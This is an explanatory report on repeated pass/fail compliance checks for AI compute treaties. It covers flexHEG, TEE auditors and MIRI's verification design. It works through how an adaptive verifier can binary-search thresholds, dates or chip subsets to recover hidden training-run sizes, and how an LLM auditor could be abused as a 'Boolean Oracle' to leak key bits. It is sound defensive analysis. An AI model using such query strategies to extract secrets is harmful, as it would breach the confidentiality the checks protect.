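# Repeated yes/no compliance checks on AI chips: what a verifier can learn, and how to limit it

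## What a pass/fail compliance check is, and what the verifier can vary

Governments that agree to limit how they train AI systems would want to check one another's data centres, but few would let a rival's inspectors read what those data centres compute. Several proposals try to solve this problem with a hardware device that both sides trust. The device examines the confidential work on site and reports only a pass or a fail.

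Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The first state later asks whether a particular training run in the second state's cluster stayed under that limit, and gets a yes or a no. It does not learn how many operations the run used, what the model is for, or what methods went into it. The state that asks is the verifier and the state that owns the chips is the prover, as in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). A verifier can sincerely want to check compliance and also want to learn the information that the check withholds.

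The answer, or verdict, carries at most one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and it carries less if the verdict was expected. A single check therefore reveals almost nothing, which is the main attraction of the scheme. But limiting each verdict to one bit doesn't limit how many verdicts the verifier can collect. If the verifier can also choose each question after seeing the previous verdict, the verdicts may together reveal the figure the check was meant to hide.

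AI chips are accelerators, usually GPUs, that specialise in the large matrix calculations that make up training. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly the number of additions and multiplications used to produce the model. Regulators already use this total as a stand-in for how capable a model is likely to be. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, US and UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. Self-reporting may be enough between friendly parties, but probably not between rivals.

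### How the hardware would reach a verdict

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one such system, flexHEG, which has two main components. The Guarantee Processor is a small chip, simple enough for outsiders to audit, that monitors the accelerator and checks its use against a set of rules. The Secure Enclosure is a casing around both chips that shows evidence of tampering or, in stronger versions, permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in. For more robust checks, Petrie and Aarne add an Interlock, which sits on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator, so the owner cannot bypass the monitor.

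A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a cheaper option than custom hardware. It is an isolated part of a processor that can prove which program it is running, and chip makers already sell it for confidential cloud computing. Petrie and Aarne think TEE-based checks would be quick to deploy but probably would not hold against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access to the machines. A state has that access to its own data centre, which is the reason for using custom hardware.

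Their scheme for counting operations across a whole cluster goes like this:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again, which wipes any leftover data.
2. Each Interlock gives itself a fresh session number and sets its count to zero.
3. While the accelerator works, the Interlock adds to the count. It could get the figures from the chip's own performance counters, from the code the chip executes, or from an estimate based on power draw.
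4. Whenever one accelerator sends data to another, its Interlock attaches its entire log. The receiving Interlock copies in any source it has not met before and, for the sources it knows, keeps the higher figure.
5. When a result leaves the cluster, a signed certificate describing the log can go with it.

The log keeps a separate entry for every source because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back with the label "3,000". A naive counter on the first chip would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the correct total is 3,000. Separate entries take little storage, about 30 megabytes for a million sources by Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

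A prover could evade this limit by finishing one large run, carrying its results out of the cluster, and bringing them back disguised as ordinary training data, with the count at zero again. To help prevent this, the Interlock records a commitment to all incoming data, which is a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) that fixes the data's contents without revealing them. An auditor can later attest to having inspected data with that fingerprint, or to having seen the same fingerprint some months earlier. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a prover who wanted to reach 10²⁷ by restarting from old results would need at least 30 months.

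At this point the system holds far more than one bit of information. It reduces this to a verdict only at the end, through what Petrie and colleagues describe as a chain of "receipts". A detailed receipt records how many operations each device contributed to some intermediate result. The guarantee processors add up these counts to produce a receipt for the total, then reduce the total to a claim that the result took fewer than some number of operations. Each receipt holds less detail than the one before, and only the final one needs to leave the building, with a cryptographic signature that the verifier can check.

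That is a good argument for the privacy of one receipt. However, the detailed log behind it survives, and the same log can support further claims with different numbers. In Petrie and Aarne's account, the certificate goes to the owner of the chips, who may choose whether to show it to anyone. That choice would give the owner little protection under a treaty that required an answer, since a rival would presumably treat silence as a fail.

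### What the prover wants to keep

The compute total is the obvious secret, because it gives some idea of how capable the model is and how much funding is behind it. A competitor could also use the start date of a run, its length and any long interruption to judge when to expect a new model and how well the cluster works.

Checks could also reveal how a model is designed and trained. Petrie and Aarne list checks that later versions might perform, including whether a workload involves reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and how long a language model's chains of reasoning are. A regulator might have good reasons to ask either question, but a competing laboratory would also like to know the answers. Training data raises a similar problem, because receipts could include hashes of the specific data used to train a model, so that the developer can later prove to an auditor what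 it used.

Military work is the most sensitive, and it is hard to keep entirely out of the records. To prove that no oversized training run took place, a prover has to account for everything its chips did and show that these workloads add up to the data centre's full capacity. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. A weapons simulation or a classified model would have to appear in those accounts, even if the treaty does not cover it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat sensitive facilities and military systems themselves as possible places for verification.

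### The four parts of a query

A query is one request for a verdict. Petrie and colleagues give the example claim that a given set of devices, up to a given moment, has always complied with a given ruleset. With the number from the operation count included, a query has four parts: the rule, the threshold, the records it covers and the time. The whole check can be thought of as a compliance oracle, which answers questions about data the asker cannot see. If three of the four parts are fixed, the verifier can still vary the other one.

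In an invented example, the prover trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations on 20,000 accelerators over 60 days, spreading the work evenly. The treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations and a reporting threshold of 10²⁵. The verifier knows the number of accelerators but not the total number of operations.

A verifier that controls the threshold can mount a simple attack by checking the same total against different thresholds. If "under 10²⁶?" gets a pass and "under 5 × 10²⁵?" gets a fail, the total lies between the two, and more questions narrow the range.

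The verifier can also narrow down the total with the threshold fixed at the reporting line, 10²⁵, by varying which chips the query covers. If it asks about 2,000 chips, which together performed 6 × 10²⁴ operations, it gets a pass. If it asks about 4,000, which performed 1.2 × 10²⁵, it gets a fail. Each chip therefore performed between 2.5 × 10²¹ and 5 × 10²¹ operations, so the total for all 20,000 is between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the same range as before.

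The verifier can vary the time of the check in much the same way. For example, it might check the whole cluster every evening to see whether the run is still under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the run passes on the ninth day and fails on the tenth, a verifier who knows the start date can work out that the cluster performs roughly 10²⁴ operations a day. It then needs only the end date to estimate the run's total.

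The verifier can learn less if the only permitted threshold is the ceiling itself. Every part of a compliant run is below the ceiling, so a query about any part passes and the verifier learns nothing unexpected. To learn more, it would have to pool records from several runs. For example, two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each pass separately, but a query that covers both fails. The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to allow pooled queries. A request for them would look innocent, because a verifier could legitimately worry that a prover might split one large run into two.

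Of the things the verifier can vary, the rule has the widest range. Changing it changes which secret the check can reveal, such as how much computation the prover ran, what kind it was, or what data it used. Rules about the kind of computation or the data are also harder to check than rules about the total amount. Petrie and Aarne expect that automatic classification of workloads could produce false positives, and they note that a developer who gets one may not want to reveal the true workload to disprove it. A wrong fail can therefore put pressure on the prover to disclose more than the one-bit result.

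Other designs deliberately let the verifier vary parts of the check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with taps on every line between a data centre and the outside world. The taps send the verifier hashes of all the traffic, while the prover keeps the traffic itself. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover must deliver the matching records to a separate secure facility, which runs the compliance check without showing the verifier the contents. The verifier can choose which records to challenge and when, and can make as many challenges as it likes.

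This freedom helps an honest verifier catch false records. If a prover misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. An honest verifier may therefore need thousands of challenges, so counting requests would not distinguish it from a spy. How the records are selected might distinguish them, because the calculation assumes random sampling, in which the verifier doesn't choose the records.

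### Who can change the question

In flexHEG, the rules are in the firmware, the low-level code of the Guarantee Processor. It can be changed, and it will need to be, because AI methods change and any early version will contain mistakes, so it matters who can approve the changes.

Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept an update only when at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. The device computes a hash of the new firmware, checks each signature against its list of authorised signers, ignores duplicates, and installs the update once it has counted *k* valid ones. They suggest that *k* could depend on the change, so a whole-system update might need a supermajority, while a change to a parameter within a set range might need only a smaller majority.

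The threshold of a compliance check is the kind of value that would usually be kept in a parameter file. Changing a parameter takes fewer signatures than a system update, which is sensible engineering because states can adjust a number without reconvening a treaty conference. Suppose there are seven signatories, and a system update needs five signatures while a parameter change needs four. A prover with two allies can then block any new firmware, but the three of them can't stop the other four states from moving the threshold up and down within its range.

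Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement for international rules is stricter. Every member of a small group of approver states must sign each change, so only provers in the group can veto a question they dislike. Updates expire after perhaps three months, but some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version if the full group fails to agree on a new one. The wording of the rules would therefore change at most a few times a year, unless the parties made updates expire sooner.

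That limit applies only to what the firmware fixes. Petrie and colleagues also want users to be able to verify whatever claims the authorities ask of them, and a threshold that arrives as part of the request might need no signatures. So much depends on whether the threshold is set in the firmware, in a parameter file, or in the request, which a treaty text could easily fail to specify.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the parties could update the classifier from time to time and rerun it on past logs to catch violations that earlier versions missed. This would deter a cheat who fears later discovery. It would also let a verifier check last year's training run for something nobody had thought to check at the time.

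The order of questions and answers matters as much as their content. A non-adaptive verifier submits all its queries before it sees any verdict. An adaptive verifier chooses each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones, so it can aim it where its remaining uncertainty is greatest, as binary search does by halving the range each time. The distinction is less clear in practice. If a treaty fixes twelve queries for the year, the process is still adaptive, though slow, when the parties meet every January and use the old verdicts to write the next twelve.

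### What exists in late 2026

No treaty uses a compliance oracle of this kind, and the central piece of hardware does not exist yet. Ansari rates twenty governance mechanisms by how near they are to use and places on-chip operation counting under "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that wide deployment would take another four years. NVIDIA's H100 accelerators already count their own operations, but firmware can access those counters and they were designed for debugging, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner.

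Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that relies on fine-grained power measurements. A verdict based on power alone would be weak. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most hidden computation that a power trace fails to rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16, more than the whole declared capacity. It fell to 0.059 only under the tightest restrictions they considered, which let the verifier, for example, re-run the declared work under the observed conditions.

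Software designs are more developed as algorithms, but they are still research. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives a procedure that loads one block of a training run into a TEE, compares it with hashes recorded earlier, recomputes the steps within a numerical tolerance, and returns PASS or FAIL. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the TEE uses hidden randomness to choose which training steps to recheck, and at the end it issues a certificate that the steps it audited matched the declared procedure. Cankaya and colleagues have specified their network device but not built it, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

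The closest commercial equivalent is a location check. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require "non-US Neocloud providers", newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use a tool named Fleet Intelligence, which it had presented as optional a year earlier. NVIDIA describes the tool as a secure way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, and reports that it now covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the tool estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays.

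NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence includes a pass/fail check that runs daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA's technical introduction, the GPU signs measurements of its own state, a remote service compares them with reference values, and the customer sees the result on a dashboard. A pass means that the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with its configuration. It does not show how many operations a training run used. The same software also streams power, temperature and utilisation data to NVIDIA's cloud service, so NVIDIA receives far more information than a one-bit pass/fail result.

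## Three views on how freely a verifier may ask

People who design confidential checks know that a verifier could use its questions to spy on the prover, but they disagree about the remedy. Some would let the verifier ask anything but cap the number of questions. Others want both sides to agree on the questions before the check begins. A third option, borrowed from statistics, is to have the device return some wrong verdicts on purpose, so that the verifier can't fully rely on any one of them.

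These ideas are at different stages of development. The most complete design for settled questions covers AI data centres under a treaty. The best-developed system that lets a verifier choose its questions, up to a cap, audits software. Deliberate noise has been used in practice for statistics about people.

### Free questions under a cap

A verifier often can't tell what to ask until it has heard some answers. Suppose a treaty bans training on a certain kind of data. The verifier asks whether the training code filters that data out, and the answer is no. That could be a violation, or a separate program might have filtered the data earlier. The verifier needs a second question to find out which. People who favour free questioning would rather allow the second question and limit the total number of questions.

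*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system that works this way. Rowstron, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues that auditors of private data currently have to choose between full disclosure and taking the owner's word. Cryptographic proofs don't solve this problem, because they deal with precise mathematical statements, not questions such as whether a program does what its documentation describes. Rowstron proposes an AI auditor, a large language model that runs inside a TEE and can read the confidential files. The verifier, which can be another AI system, asks it questions.

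A session runs as follows:

1. The prover signs a ticket that sets the maximum number of questions (40 in Rowstron's example) and the number of times the auditor may consult the files for each one (50).
2. The prover starts the auditor inside the TEE. The hardware signs a statement of which program is running, so both sides can confirm that it is the published auditor.
3. The prover sends the auditor a signed list with a hash of every file. If a file later fails to match its hash, the auditor aborts the session.
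4. The verifier asks a question. The auditor searches the files, reads what it needs, and answers true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter blocks every other output, and the verifier gets no explanation.
5. The prover countersigns the answer, and the auditor issues the verifier a certificate for that question.
6. The verifier chooses its next question in the light of the answers so far, while the auditor keeps count and enforces the limit.
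7. At the end the auditor writes a full log of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the prover can read it. The prover can produce the log in court if someone disputes the result.

Rowstron acknowledges the danger in step 6. A hostile verifier could use the auditor as a "Boolean Oracle" and ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then whether the second is, and so on. This would reveal a key of *L* bits in *L* questions.

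The cap on questions protects secrets by limiting how much the verifier can learn. With four possible answers, each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 questions release at most 80 bits. A verifier who has learned 80 bits of a 256-bit key must still guess the other 176, which is infeasible, and an AI model's weights contain far more information than a key. The limit holds whatever the verifier asks, so nobody has to judge whether a question is innocent. However, it applies only to a single session, and the prover decides how many tickets to issue.

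Rowstron tested whether such short answers can support a real audit, using 21 computer science papers with published code and treating the code as private. The verifier received each paper and had to settle five broad questions about the code, such as whether it implements the system the paper describes. The verifier broke each question into smaller ones that the auditor could answer with true or false.

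When asked whether the code implemented the paper, the verifier answered yes for 18 papers, partly for two and no for one. When asked whether the published results came from that code, it answered yes for 19 and no for two. Rowstron checked the five unexpected answers by hand and thought they were right. As a control, Rowstron then paired each codebase with a wrong paper, and the verifier correctly answered no to both questions all 21 times.

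The other three questions were about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper shouldn't have affected the answers, yet 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron also ran a coding tool with full access to the same files. Its conclusions differed from 11 of the 105 original ones, all on these three questions. In one case the verifier concluded that a codebase was complete, while the tool found that its source files were empty skeletons. So the method seems good at matching code to a description but less reliable on matters of judgement.

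A full audit took 20 to 85 minutes and 23 to 54 questions. Seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40 questions, so a 40-question limit on the whole audit would have cut them short. The experiment measured accuracy and speed, and Rowstron reports no attempt to extract secrets under the cap. The prototype was also less private than the design, because it only emulated the TEE and its auditor sent material from the files to Google's Gemini model over the internet.

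Free questioning exposed a missing feature during development. Rowstron ran the system on its own code and an early draft of the paper, and the verifier correctly reported that the code did not yet include the cap on questions described in the draft.

### Questions settled in advance

The case for fixing the questions starts from greater distrust of the verifier. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that both sides are hostile states with the best hackers in the world, and that the verifier is trying to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data. The 2026 working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It builds on the network taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed, and adds the place where the checking happens.

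The central idea is to separate collecting evidence from judging it. As before, the verifier receives only hashes of the network traffic. The prover can add a list of claims about which hashes belong to which jobs. Because the hashes already fix the records, the prover can't change them after learning what the verifier wants to see.

Later the verifier challenges a random sample of the hashes. The prover feeds the matching data into a set of computers inside its own facility that have no outside network connection. There are at least three of these computers, one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the declared computation, and screens the result for compliance. The computers compare verdicts, and nothing leaves them unless the verdicts agree.

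Only a minimal output leaves, in a format both parties agreed on beforehand. If there is no problem, the verifier might get back only the hashes it challenged. If there is, the output could identify the hashes of the suspicious data. Both parties see the same output, so the prover knows exactly what the verifier has learned.

Random sampling matters to the argument because it suggests that an honest verifier doesn't need to choose its targets. Cankaya assumes that a state cheating on a treaty wants to stay hidden, so it has to worry about being caught even once. A few thousand random checks would probably catch a prover who misreports one record in a thousand, whatever the size of the data centre. The verifier also learns little from each check. If a check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, its result reveals about 0.01 bits on average, compared with a full bit for a question that a spy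 has chosen to split the possibilities evenly.

Cankaya is much stricter about leaks to the verifier than about leaks to the prover. A prover has to move a lot of data in and out of its chips to run a large hidden workload, so Cankaya considers it enough to keep secret channels there below kilobits per second. Some of the auditing machines, however, belong to the verifier and handle model weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential" there. A dishonest machine could leak one bit by failing on purpose, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a budget for faults.

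The questions can change in this design, because the auditing machines can run new screening software on old records, much as Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG. The machines could be restricted to programs that both parties have signed. Without that restriction, the verifier could write a new question into the software, and the prover would lose much of the protection.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a protocol based on joint signatures, though for monitoring AI companies' customers rather than for treaties. AI companies monitor their customers' conversations for signs of misuse, and a customer has no technical means of telling whether a filter that supposedly looks for weapons research also looks for something else. Under the protocol, the company and the customer sign a plan, and an AI model inside a TEE carries it out.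 The system never evaluates a query outside the plan, and any change of scope needs new signatures from both.

A working prototype of this idea, known as auditor in a box, shows how narrow such a plan can be. The plan lists the input data, each processing step (including the exact wording of any instructions to the AI model) and the permitted output. The last step can be a few lines of ordinary code that release only one bit per run, however badly the AI model behaves.

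Its designers also suggest a version for repeated audits. An independent evaluator with access to an AI company decides which questions are worth asking, such as whether the company is training on its model's written reasoning. The evaluator turns such a question into a fixed program that might release one bit a week, and returns periodically to check that the program is still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions. At that rate, the program would take about a year and a half to release the 80 bits that one of Rowstron's sessions allows.

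The closest thing to practical experience comes from safety testing. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), auditors and model providers load the model, the audit code and the test data into a TEE, which runs the tests and publishes signed results in a public registry. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported a live trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model. The outside evaluators wanted to keep their test prompts secret from Google, which wanted to keep its model secret from them. Code could run in the TEE only after both sides had approved it.

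The trial suggests that parties with competing interests can agree on a question before running it, though perhaps not easily. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing costs. The evaluators went ahead even though some of Google's code relied on proprietary components they couldn't inspect. A rival state would probably be less willing to do so. The output also contained much more information than a pass or fail, because in one test the evaluators' staff read and graded the model's replies.

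### Answers with noise added

Unlike caps and agreed questions, differential privacy doesn't assume that the device will give accurate answers. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probability of any output, usually achieved by adding random noise to the answers. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) describes the result as plausible deniability, meaning that someone who sees the answer can't be confident whether a particular person's data was in the dataset.

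In a compliance check, the device might sometimes report a pass as a fail or a fail as a pass, so the verifier could never be sure that a single verdict was correct. An advantage of this approach over the others is that its guarantee doesn't depend on what the verifier asks or already knows, so nobody has to foresee clever questions or argue about whether a request is suspicious.

A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. In the basic version, adding or removing one person's record can make any output at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 1.65 at ε = 0.5 and about 1.05 at ε = 0.05. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

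Audits can remain reliable when noise is added to their results. *Access Denied* (2025) tested this for audits of decision-making algorithms, using tables that count how often an algorithm is right or wrong. For a sample of 1,000 people, the noisy tables were reliable down to an ε of about 0.5. With more than 5,000 people, they could stay reliable at 0.05. The study concludes that auditors can have dependable statistics and strong privacy at once. This depends on a large sample, because noise that hides one person barely changes a count of thousands. A verdict on a single training run lacks this advantage because it covers only one case.

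Statisticians also use noise to deal with repeated questions. A holdout is data that researchers set aside to test their conclusions. If they keep consulting it and adjusting their ideas, they end up fitting chance patterns in the holdout, and it stops being a fair test. Reusable holdouts are designed to prevent this by passing answers through a noisy filter. They rely on a connection between differential privacy and statistical generalisation, meaning whether a finding also holds for new data. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses the same connection to test whether a system delivers the privacy it promises. A researcher who keeps consulting a holdout is in much the same position as a verifier who keeps consulting the prover's records, even if the researcher means no harm.

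A short search found no proposals to add noise to the verdicts of AI chips. The MIRI design keeps its verdicts exact, but it picks records at random and can randomise when a message leaves, so that the timing carries no hidden signal.

Noise would fit badly into that design because it relies on several machines producing identical outputs. If each machine added its own noise, the machines would often disagree and release nothing. Random-looking output also gives a dishonest machine somewhere to hide a message. The machines would need to share random numbers that neither side could predict or control. That may be possible, since Cankaya and colleagues say their network device already uses coin-flip protocols, in which mutually distrustful parties generate random numbers together.

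### Designs that mix the views

Few designers rely on only one approach. Rowstron suggests that a prover who wants more control could approve each question before the auditor answers it, which would combine the cap with the joint approval that auditor in a box requires. Auditor in a box both fixes the question and limits the output of each run.

Cankaya thinks the software layer of Agentic Witnessing could run on the MIRI system's auditing machines to answer questions that simple programs can't, such as what a customer used a model for. But Rowstron's system relies on commercial TEE hardware, and Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust any chip maker to resist pressure from a foreign government or its own. The MIRI paper also proposes that the prover could label its hashes by type, so that the verifier could check items such as model outputs and skip routine file transfers. This would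 make checks more efficient, but it would also restore some of the verifier's choice over what to check, which random sampling had removed.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting outside evaluators see more. They would receive signals from a model's internal computations through a standard interface that hides the raw parameters. Everything they take away would pass through a controlled exit that limits how much they can extract. Either a cap or noise could impose this limit.

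### Where the views disagree

The three views differ most on how much leakage a prover can tolerate. Rowstron is comfortable with 80 bits per session, while Cankaya worries about fewer than ten. The figures measure slightly different things, because Rowstron's is a ceiling on permitted answers and Cankaya's concerns covert leaks, but either way the prover loses bits it wanted to keep secret.

The views differ largely because they concern different kinds of secrets. Rowstron's examples are encryption keys and model weights, which are long. Keys are also random, so knowing part of one doesn't help with guessing the rest. The size of a training run is a much smaller secret. If the verifier already knows the order of magnitude, a total rounded to two digits has only 90 possible values, and seven yes/no answers can identify it. Facts about how a model works may be smaller still. For example, whether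 a laboratory uses a particular training method is one bit, but a competitor might pay a great deal for it.

It's also unclear how quickly a verifier could collect the bits it wants. Each answer reveals at most two bits, and answers in an honest audit often reveal less because they are predictable. A spy would get closer to the maximum by choosing questions whose answers it couldn't predict. Whether a cap is safe therefore depends on how much a hostile verifier could learn with its best strategy, which an average over honest audits could badly understate.

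Caps and noise would also fail in different ways. Under a cap, a verifier gets exact answers until it runs out of queries, and then it can't ask more even if it is honest and has a real suspicion. Noise doesn't impose that limit, but a patient verifier might repeat a question and average the answers. A government that receives a fail would also have to decide whether to accuse a rival, knowing that the deliberately added noise may have caused the result.

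Finally, the three views differ on who chooses the question. Rowstron lets the verifier choose, so it can follow up on a suspicion. Cankaya has records chosen mostly at random, and auditor in a box gives each side a veto over the plan. An honest prover can use its veto to prevent spying, but a dishonest prover can use it to block a question that would expose it.

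## How quickly yes/no answers reveal a hidden number

When the secret is a single number, such as the size of a training run, a hostile verifier using its best strategy could learn a lot about it, and we can calculate exactly how much.

A verifier that asks *k* yes/no questions can receive any of 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. Its conclusion can depend only on the sequence it receives, so *k* exact answers can separate at most 2ᵏ possibilities. To be sure of identifying one of *N* possibilities, the verifier needs at least log₂ *N* questions.

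Binary search reaches that limit. *Privacy-Resolution Tradeoff for Adaptive Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) gives an example in which the hidden number is 3 and the questioner knows only that it is from 1 to 16. The questioner asks whether it is greater than 8 (no), 4 (no), 2 (yes) and 3 (no). The number of candidates falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so log₂ 16 = 4 questions are enough.

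Prior knowledge shortens the search. Suppose a run could have any of eight sizes, but the verifier's intelligence service thinks one of them has a 50% chance of being correct. Repeatedly halving the list takes three questions. If the verifier asks about the most likely size first, it finishes after one question half the time, and the average drops to about 2.4. Shannon's entropy measures the average information in the secret, in bits. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) shows that a questioner who may ask only "is it under *c*?" and "is it exactly *c*?" needs, on average, at most one question more than the entropy. Restricting a verifier to these two kinds of question therefore protects very little.

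### Measuring a training run

Suppose the verifier knows only that a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, and can set the threshold itself. The true total is 6 × 10²⁵, as in the earlier example. The range covers a factor of 1,000, so the verifier halves it on a logarithmic scale. The first threshold is 3.16 × 10²⁵, about 32 times the bottom of the range and a 32nd of the top.

| Question | Threshold | Verdict | Range left |
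|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 × 10²⁵ | fail | 3.16 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 1.78 × 10²⁶ | pass | 3.16 × 10²⁵ to 1.78 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 7.50 × 10²⁵ | pass | 3.16 × 10²⁵ to 7.50 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 4.87 × 10²⁵ | fail | 4.87 × 10²⁵ to 7.50 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 6.04 × 10²⁵ | pass | 4.87 × 10²⁵ to 6.04 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 5.42 × 10²⁵ | fail | 5.42 × 10²⁵ to 6.04 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 | 5.73 × 10²⁵ | fail | 5.73 × 10²⁵ to 6.04 × 10²⁵ |

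After *k* answers, the top of the range is 10^(3/2^k) times the bottom. Seven answers leave a range about 5.5% wide, and ten leave one about 0.7% wide. Forty questions, the cap in Rowstron's example, would be enough to narrow the range to about 0.7% for each of four runs. The search can't be more accurate than the hardware's count, though, and a count based on power draw might be off by much more than 0.7%.

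Using a logarithmic scale makes the first answer more informative if the verifier thinks each power of ten is equally likely. In that case, there is a 90% chance that the total is below the ordinary midpoint of the range, about 5 × 10²⁶, so asking about that midpoint first would yield about 0.47 bits instead of a full bit.

### Searching when the threshold can't move

If the treaty fixes the threshold, the verifier can search over dates instead. Suppose the only permitted threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and the device keeps a 90-day log of a run that performs 1.6 × 10²³ operations a day. The verifier asks whether the running total was still under the threshold at the end of day 45, and gets a pass. It then asks about day 68 (fail) and day 56 (pass). At the start, there are 91 possibilities, because the total could have crossed the threshold on any of the 90 days or not at all. Seven yes/no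 answers can distinguish up to 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, so seven questions are always enough to find the day or show that the total never crossed.

In this example, the run's total passed 10²⁵ operations on day 63. A verifier who knows when the run began can divide 10²⁵ by 62 and by 63 to learn that the cluster averaged between 1.59 and 1.61 × 10²³ operations a day. If the cluster kept up that speed for all 90 days, the run's total was about 1.4 × 10²⁵. The verifier can learn this in an afternoon by searching the stored log, whereas daily checks on a live run would have taken nine weeks.

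An average can hide a pause, because a fast run with a two-week break can reach the threshold on the same day as a slow, steady run. If the verifier can also choose the day counting starts, it can compare different stretches of the log to look for the break.

The verifier can narrow the range just as well by keeping the threshold fixed and changing the number of chips it asks about. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the prover's 20,000 chips passed at a threshold of 10²⁵ and 4,000 failed. The verifier can then ask about 3,000 chips (pass), 3,500 (fail), 3,250 (pass), 3,375 (fail) and 3,312 (pass). If the work is spread evenly, these seven answers show that the whole run used between 5.93 and 6.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

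Both searches rely on totals that only go up. A pass on day 56 means every earlier day would also pass, and a fail on day 68 means every later day would also fail. The answer to a question such as "did the cluster run any reinforcement learning on day 56?" gives no such information about other days, so the verifier can't find the right day by repeatedly halving the range.

### If the verifier must list its questions first

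A verifier that must submit all its thresholds before it hears any verdict needs *N* − 1 thresholds to separate *N* values, because two neighbouring values give identical answers unless a threshold lies between them. To place the run in one of 128 bands, it would need 127 comparisons instead of seven. With only seven thresholds, it would get eight bands, and the top of each would be about 2.4 times the bottom.

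Revising the list occasionally lets the verifier regain much of what it lost. Twelve thresholds divide a range into 13 bands. If the parties write twelve new thresholds a year later, all inside the band they found, the result is as precise as dividing the original range into 169 bands. After a third year it is equivalent to 2,197 bands, which fixes the total to within about 0.3%. An annual list therefore protects a run only if later lists can't be applied to the same records.

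A pre-set list of questions also gives weak protection if the verifier can ask something other than "under X?". If the 128 bands are numbered from 0 to 127 in binary, the verifier can identify the band with seven pre-set questions, each checking whether one digit is a 1. The first digit shows whether the total is in the upper half of the range, so checking it is an ordinary threshold question. The last digit shows whether the band's number is odd, so a "yes" covers 64 separate slivers of the range. No genuine treaty limit looks like that, and a careful reader would object to the question, but it might be harder to spot inside a long screening program.

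Unlike pre-set questions, adaptive ones can leak the prover's secret to outsiders. Sun and Zhou point out that someone who sees only the questions in their example, without the answers, can tell that the number is 3 or 4. In the table above, the thresholds alone show that the total is between 5.42 and 6.04 × 10²⁵. A treaty body that published its queries for transparency could therefore reveal most of the secret.

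### What happened with dating apps

Researchers have carried out this kind of search on popular dating apps. *Swipe Left for Identity Theft* (Dhondt, Le Pochat et al., 2024) examined 15 apps with at least 10 million downloads each, using only profiles the researchers had created. On six of the apps, the researchers could work out a user's near-exact location. Grindr exposed exact distances and happn exposed rounded ones, while Badoo, Bumble, Hinge and Hily were vulnerable through a yes/no signal.

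The signal came from the distance filter. A user can ask to see only people within, say, 5 km, and any given person then either appears or doesn't. Hinge and Hily didn't display distances at all, but their filters still used exact ones. Dhondt and colleagues call the attack "oracle trilateration":

1. The attacker learns the target's rough location, such as the city on the profile, and sets a false position there.
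2. The attacker moves the false position in small steps until the target drops out of the results. At that point the target is exactly the filter distance away.
3. The attacker does the same in two other directions.
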